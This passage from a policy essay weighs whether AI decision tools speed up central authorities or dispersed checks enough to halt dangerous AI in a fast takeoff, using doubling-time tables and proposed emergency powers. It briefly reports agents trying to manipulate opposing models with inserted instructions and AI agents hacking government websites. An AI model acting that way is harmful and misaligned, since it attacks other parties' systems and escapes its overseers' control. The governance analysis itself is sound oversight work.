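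*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) tested AI on mediating disputes. Language models and people read 50 written disputes, chose how a mediator should intervene and wrote the mediator's message. Judges who did not know whether a model or a person had produced each response rated the models' choice of intervention as equal to or better than the people's in 62% of cases, and their messages in 84%. The disputes were invented for the study, so the results do not show whether real parties would accept the advice or stay in mediation.

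*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, describes an international competition in which people negotiated only through AI agents, for which they wrote the instructions. The agents held more than 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better on the main measures of success, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. Some agents tried to manipulate the opposing model with inserted instructions. Companies that let agents negotiate in a crisis would have to protect them against such manipulation, and doing so could use up some of the time the agents save.

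None of these experiments tested whether AI shortened the time to a binding decision. Even if AI speeds up negotiation, approval could remain the bottleneck. Suppose ten companies need 10 days to negotiate a joint response and another 20 to get approval from their lawyers and directors. An AI mediator that cuts the negotiation to one day reduces the total from 30 days to 21. AI might help more by making standing agreements, like the ones Chatham House recommends, easy enough to negotiate before a crisis.

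A better experiment would give groups of real companies the same simulated incident and assign an AI mediator to a random half of the groups. Researchers would measure how many hours passed before every company in a group signed an agreement with penalties, then check whether the companies kept to it.

### Who is entitled to act

A network may detect a danger quickly and agree about it, yet have no member with the authority to stop it. An evaluator can publish a warning and a journalist can print it, but neither can order a company to suspend a model. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei had compared outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges thinks the comparison fails because bank supervisors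 have state power. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic's staff, citing METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

Defenders of networks can reply that one actor can raise the alarm and others with more power can respond. A court can issue an injunction, an insurer can refuse to renew a policy, a customer can cancel a contract, and a rival firm can block an agent from its own servers. Each can act without the others' consent. A warning from METR could therefore lead to action even though METR cannot give orders.

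The Medicare breach gives this reply some support. Services Australia was already making repairs days before the prime minister's office heard about the incident, so the people who ran the portal could protect it without waiting for the government's leaders.

But they protected only their own portal. Suppose an agent is attacking 55 websites, and their owners take an average of 20 days to close the weakness, with wide variation. By the same kind of arithmetic as for the twenty monitors, half the sites are safe after about 14 days and the last one after about 92. The developer could end the danger to all 55 by suspending the agent. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) reported evidence that OpenAI's agents might still have been active in September, months after the first incidents.

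Courts, insurers and customers can put pressure on a developer to suspend an agent, but at different speeds. A large customer can cancel within hours if its contract allows it. An insurer may have to wait until the policy is renewed. In an emergency, a court can sometimes act within a day, but only if somebody with the right to sue brings the case and can show evidence of harm. That evidence may be in the developer's own files.

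A national government may also lack the necessary authority. After the Medicare breach, Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police. His government could order its own agencies to repair their websites, but the agent belonged to an American company, and Australia was still preparing its AI safety legislation. A central authority could have stopped the agent sooner than the network only if it had been in the right country and already had the power to order it stopped.

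## What the answer changes if AI advances very quickly

A government with the legal power to stop a dangerous AI system still has to use it in time. According to the centralization case, only a single authority could do so in a fast takeoff. Written out, the argument is:

1. The time between the first sign of a serious problem and irreversible harm will be short.
2. Courts, auditors, rival firms and other dispersed checks would take longer than that.
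3. A central authority would not.
4. Its speed is worth the danger of concentrating so much power.
5. Therefore, one authority should control advanced AI.

AI decision tools most directly affect how long the network and the authority take, but they also affect the rest of the argument. The models that read reports for an agency also write code for AI developers, so the tools may improve fastest just when the time before the deadline is shrinking fastest. If the tools let an authority work with fewer officials, fewer people could refuse an unlawful order, which makes concentrated power more dangerous.

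A central authority can meet a deadline that dispersed checks miss only if the deadline falls between their two response times. With AI tools, the hypothetical agency takes 114 days and the network takes 82, so the agency never meets a deadline that the network misses. If a leader abolishes the agency's approval stage, its response time falls to 54 days, and it alone can meet a 70-day deadline. Both could meet a 90-day deadline, and neither could meet a 40-day one.

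### Counting doublings

Whether 114 days is a long time depends on how quickly AI improves. One way to measure this is to count how many times AI capability, for example the length of the tasks AI can complete, doubles during a response. If a response takes T days and capability doubles every d days, the number of doublings is T/d.

If AI capability doubles every 180 days, a 114-day response lasts 0.6 doublings, and AI is about one and a half times as capable at the end as at the start. If it doubles every 14 days, the same response lasts 8.1 doublings, and AI becomes about 280 times as capable.

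Both rates are invented, but the slow one is close to recent experience. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. The fast rate would be new, but it is within the range of some forecasts. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 40% likely that, once AI had fully automated AI research, three years of progress would take four months or less. At one doubling per 5.5 months, three years of progress is about 6.5 doublings, and fitting them into four months would mean a doubling every 19 days or faster. This conversion is rough because Davidson and Houlden did not measure progress by task length.

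At the fast rate, the agency's analysis and drafting take 0.3 doublings with AI tools, while approval takes 4.3 and implementation takes 2.1. Even instant analysis and drafting would leave 7.9 of the 8.1 doublings, so the outcome depends mostly on how long people take to authorize the order and carry it out.

Suppose the harm becomes irreversible four doublings after the first sign.

| Capability doubles every | Deadline | Agency with approval (114 days) | Network (82 days) | Agency without approval (54 days) |
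|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 720 days | In time | In time | In time |
| 25 days | 100 days | Too late | In time | In time |
| 14 days | 56 days | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 7 days | 28 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |

In this example, if capability doubles about every 13.5 to 20 days, only an agency with no approval stage can respond in time. Other figures would move or widen that range, but a central authority's speed would still be unnecessary if AI improved slowly enough and insufficient if it improved quickly enough. At the 14-day rate, the agency also has only two days to spare, which leaves no time for a second attempt if its order hits the wrong system.

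### Powers authorized in advance

Legislators can shorten approval by authorizing action before an emergency. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes such a power in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill Trahan has since revised. An outside evaluator who found that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use on a preliminary judgment and, if the danger was close enough, without warning the company. If the evaluator and the Secretary each took three days, approval would take 6 days instead of 60, a difference of almost four doublings at the fast rate.

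The Secretary can act sooner because the company's objections are heard after the order instead of before it. The company could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. A preliminary order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and Congress would receive a copy of each. These are substantial checks, but at the fast rate a company under a mistaken 90-day order could fall more than six doublings behind its rivals. If the order was justified, those rivals might reach the same dangerous capability while it was in force. The Secretary would then have reason to suspend all of them, though each order needs a finding about a particular model.

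Two other American proposals include emergency powers. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm". The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, includes what one sponsor calls "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

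The US government has already acted this quickly under existing powers. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* dates the directive to three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is the best evidence here that a central authority can meet a very short deadline. But if the first sign of a problem was Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, the response took about two months.

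A directive issued quickly can also be mistaken. RUSI reports a disagreement over the security flaw that partly prompted this one. Mozilla's comparison of models suggests that Fable 5 had a public list price in August, so the withdrawal apparently did not last. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the government was right. An executive order earlier that month had set up a review of powerful models before release, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had still not published the review's framework by October. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the executive order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts.

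Politics delayed even this order. According to Lawfare, objections from David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly derailed an earlier draft, and the president signed a changed version twelve days later. A twelve-day delay hardly matters at the slow rate, but it is most of the doubling time at the fast rate.

A government that found even six days too long could let an AI monitoring program issue the orders. Legislators would define in advance what counts as dangerous, and the program would suspend any system that met the definition. Approval would take seconds, but no official would check whether a hospital relied on the system, or refuse an order that served the president's interests instead of the public's. A court would have trouble reviewing the decision if nobody could reconstruct how the program reached it.

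If such a program checked 10,000 AI agents a day and wrongly suspended 0.1% of them, it would stop ten harmless agents every day. If each suspension expired after 24 hours unless a person confirmed it, officials could review those ten cases and limit the damage. Human approval would then come after the action, so this arrangement suits only actions that people can undo, such as a pause.

Advance approval or an automated order doesn't by itself shorten implementation, because the company still has to find and stop every running copy of the system. Regular drills would help, and officials who already work inside the company might too.

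### Timetables of actual rules

Governments and companies have usually allowed months or years to set up new controls on AI. The table converts some of these periods into doublings. For the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement between President Trump and six AI companies, the count starts at the signing on 29 September 2026. For the EU, it starts on 27 July 2026, when an amendment postponing duties for high-risk AI systems came into force, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

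| Measure | Deadline or start | Days | Doublings at 180 days | Doublings at 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord: safety team and external auditor | 31 December 2026 | 93 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Accord: minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | 124 | 0.7 | 8.9 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version: three sets of rules | 180-day limit | 180 | 1.0 | 13 |
| EU: first group of high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | 493 | 2.7 | 35 |
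| SAFE AI Act draft: most measures | 18 months | About 548 | 3.0 | 39 |
| EU: second group of high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 | 737 | 4.1 | 53 |

These are setup times, not response times for a particular incident. The largest numbers should not be taken literally, because 39 doublings would multiply capability by about 550 billion, but they do imply that a government that began writing such rules during a fast takeoff would finish after it was over. At the slow rate, the Accord's deadlines look reasonable, and even the 18-month wait might be tolerable.

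The Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no dates for its first 65 days. The White House announced dates on 3 December, but nothing sets a date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That description fits the Medicare break-in well, but a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

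The SAFE AI Act draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this timing the draft's biggest problem. If the delay covers the government evaluators whom the bill would place inside AI companies, the Secretary would have the power to stop a dangerous model during those 18 months but would lack the best means of recognizing one.

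An international authority would probably take longer still. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade negotiations. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect talks to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake in a technology, or know much more about it, than others. AI tools could reduce the difference in knowledge, but not in stakes.

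A government could avoid this delay by creating the authority before anyone needs it. But Cihon and colleagues warn that an established central body can be brittle. Companies have only one institution to lobby, its procedures are hard to change, and when it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. In a fast takeoff, an authority designed for last year's AI systems could quickly apply rules that are wrong for the current ones.

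Fragmented institutions can also leave a bad rule in place for a long time. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. This contradiction lasted almost three decades. Cihon and colleagues blame such problems on the lack of a central environmental authority. They conclude that brittleness depends more on an institution's design than on how centralized it is, and suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation. The FRONTIER Act applies the same principle with orders that expire within weeks.

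### Who has the best models

How much AI helps dispersed actors depends on which models they can get. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla, using task length instead, puts the average lag at about 4.4 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity, which matters most against an agent that breaks into servers.

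A three-month lag is half a doubling at the slow rate, so the best closed model is about 1.4 times as capable as the best open-weight one. At the fast rate, the same lag is more than six doublings, a factor of about 100. Auditors using the open-weight model might then be unable to understand what the newest system was doing, however many of them there were. The lag in days would shrink if open-weight developers used AI to speed up their own research, and grow if the leading companies had far more computing power with which to do the same.

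Most defenders can also pay for closed models, but the developer decides who gets them and when. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, then added another 150 organizations in June, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, came out about two months after the April announcement. Two months is a third of a doubling at the slow rate and more than four doublings at the fast rate.

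Restricted release can protect people who never get the model, because a technology company that uses it to find a flaw in its software can repair the flaw for all its users. It does much less to help the journalists, courts and small audit firms that are supposed to notice when a large company misbehaves. A network in which only large companies have the best tools may therefore be poor at checking those companies, even if it is good at repairing software.

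The government may not have the lead either. The June executive order lets it see powerful new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to Lawfare. Thirty days is about two doublings at the fast rate. That is a useful head start over everyone except the developer, whose staff were already using the model before the government saw it. The leading developers already have stronger models than the ones they sell.

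A developer's lead would matter most if the developer used each new model mainly to build the next one. It might then delay releasing either model, and a government that gets access only shortly before release would see neither. The SAFE AI Act draft addresses this by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. Without such access, the central authority with the best AI in a fast takeoff would probably be a company, with one chief executive and no general duty to the public.

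### Whether turbulence favors local decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of upheaval, and a fast takeoff would be one. If an order takes 60 days to approve at the fast rate, it rests on a description of a system that has since become about 20 times as capable. Someone who watches the system every day would have newer information.

Aghion and colleagues tested this idea against a plausible rival, that a crisis might favor centralized firms because local managers would avoid painful decisions such as closing a plant. In their study of the Great Recession, decentralized firms did better in the hardest-hit sectors. They found a similar pattern when they measured turbulence by how quickly companies' products changed.

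But headquarters could still overrule the plant managers, so the study is stronger evidence for delegation within an organization than for a network without a common superior. The recession also lasted long enough for managers to see the results of one decision before making the next, and they might not have time to do that in an AI takeoff that lasts weeks.

In a fast takeoff, turbulence is a reason to let local actors defend their own systems, but it is weak evidence that they could also stop a developer from training a more capable AI.

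### Whether the speed is worth the power

Even if a central authority would react faster, centralizing AI development could leave less time to react. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if Western countries merged their most advanced AI development into a single project. The project would have no Western rivals to race against, but it could develop AI faster by combining everyone's computing power, although more bureaucracy and less innovation might slow it down. China might also speed up its own work in response.

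A single project would have more power than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its mistakes or abuses. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the access lag could grow. Rules could require it to share models and accept oversight, but Forethought points out that such rules are easier to abandon than competition. Forethought's best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power.

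Forethought's judgment depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is less than 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project would halve that risk but add eight percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. To someone who thinks the two disasters equally bad, the project looks harmful if the original risk of catastrophe is 10%, because it removes five points of risk and adds eight. It looks worthwhile if the original risk is 40%, because it then removes 20 points. Better AI decision tools would not settle this disagreement, which is mostly about how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe.

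*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, rejects the idea that safety requires any single entity to be in charge. It points out that the United States had real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and faced real terrorists when the National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, but that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. The comparison is a useful warning about emergency powers, but it is less convincing about a danger that could become irreversible within weeks, since the United States had years to reconsider both policies. However, a dictatorship with very advanced AI might also be irreversible, so the short deadline is not only an argument for central control.

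Forethought also describes options that fall between a single project and unrestricted competition. Several companies could develop AI but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable systems. Alternatively, a single project could train and test the most advanced models but share slightly weaker ones with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. With several developers, more outside experts could check the central body's decisions, and the body would decide on approval before the danger appeared rather than during it.

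### Four outcomes

If AI speeds up central authorities more than pluralist networks, the case for centralization gets stronger only where the authority ends up faster than the networks and fast enough to meet the deadline. There, its speed advantage justifies giving it the power to halt dangerous systems quickly, but not necessarily control over all AI development. Slowing development would still help, because the authority would have more time to check its orders.

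AI might instead help networks more, particularly if auditors, courts and security teams get good models and reliable evidence. They would then meet many deadlines they now miss, and there would be little reason to concentrate power for speed. Governments could do more good by shortening the access lag and protecting employees who report problems. They might still need a narrow power to halt a developer who ignores the network's warnings. Slower development would also help, because the network would be fewer doublings behind.

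If AI speeds up both by the same proportion, the faster one stays faster, but its lead in days shrinks. For example, if an authority takes 80 days and a network 120, and AI halves both times, the authority's lead falls from 40 days to 20. This shorter lead is a weaker reason to accept the danger of concentrated power. But 20 days at the fast rate is 1.4 doublings, while 40 days at the slow rate is only 0.2, so the shorter lead could matter more. A hybrid is most attractive here, with local actors defending their own systems and a central body holding expiring emergency powers for the few actions that only it could take.

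If AI advances very quickly, decision tools may not speed up either central authorities or pluralist networks enough to prevent harm. It took 87 and 100 days for the two attempted or successful hacks of government websites in June 2026 to draw a response or even a warning, which would be more than six doublings at the fast rate. If delays like these continue, giving more authority to either the faster or the slower side would not prevent the harm. A central body might still be useful for approving dangerous projects in advance.

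Slowing AI development helps every responder, so nobody has to know beforehand which is faster. If a response takes T days, keeping it within k doublings requires capability to take at least T/k days to double. For the agency's 114-day response to span no more than one doubling, a government would have to limit development to one doubling every 114 days. If the agency cut its response to 54 days, the government could permit development about twice as fast. The SAFE AI Act draft would allow such a limit because, as Hashim and colleagues explain, it lets the government's AI testing center require companies to set and obey bounds on how quickly capabilities grow.

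Such a limit would have to be in force before the takeoff, and it would work best if other countries adopted it too. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind, so the United States could lose its lead within about three months of pausing if Chinese developers kept up their pace, or sooner if they had stronger unreleased models. A larger lead would allow a longer pause, as Forethought notes, but trying to build one could speed up the race. An agreement would avoid speeding up the race, but it would require the slow negotiations that Cihon and colleagues describe. If governments wanted an agreement, AI tools could help them draft it and check whether others were keeping it.
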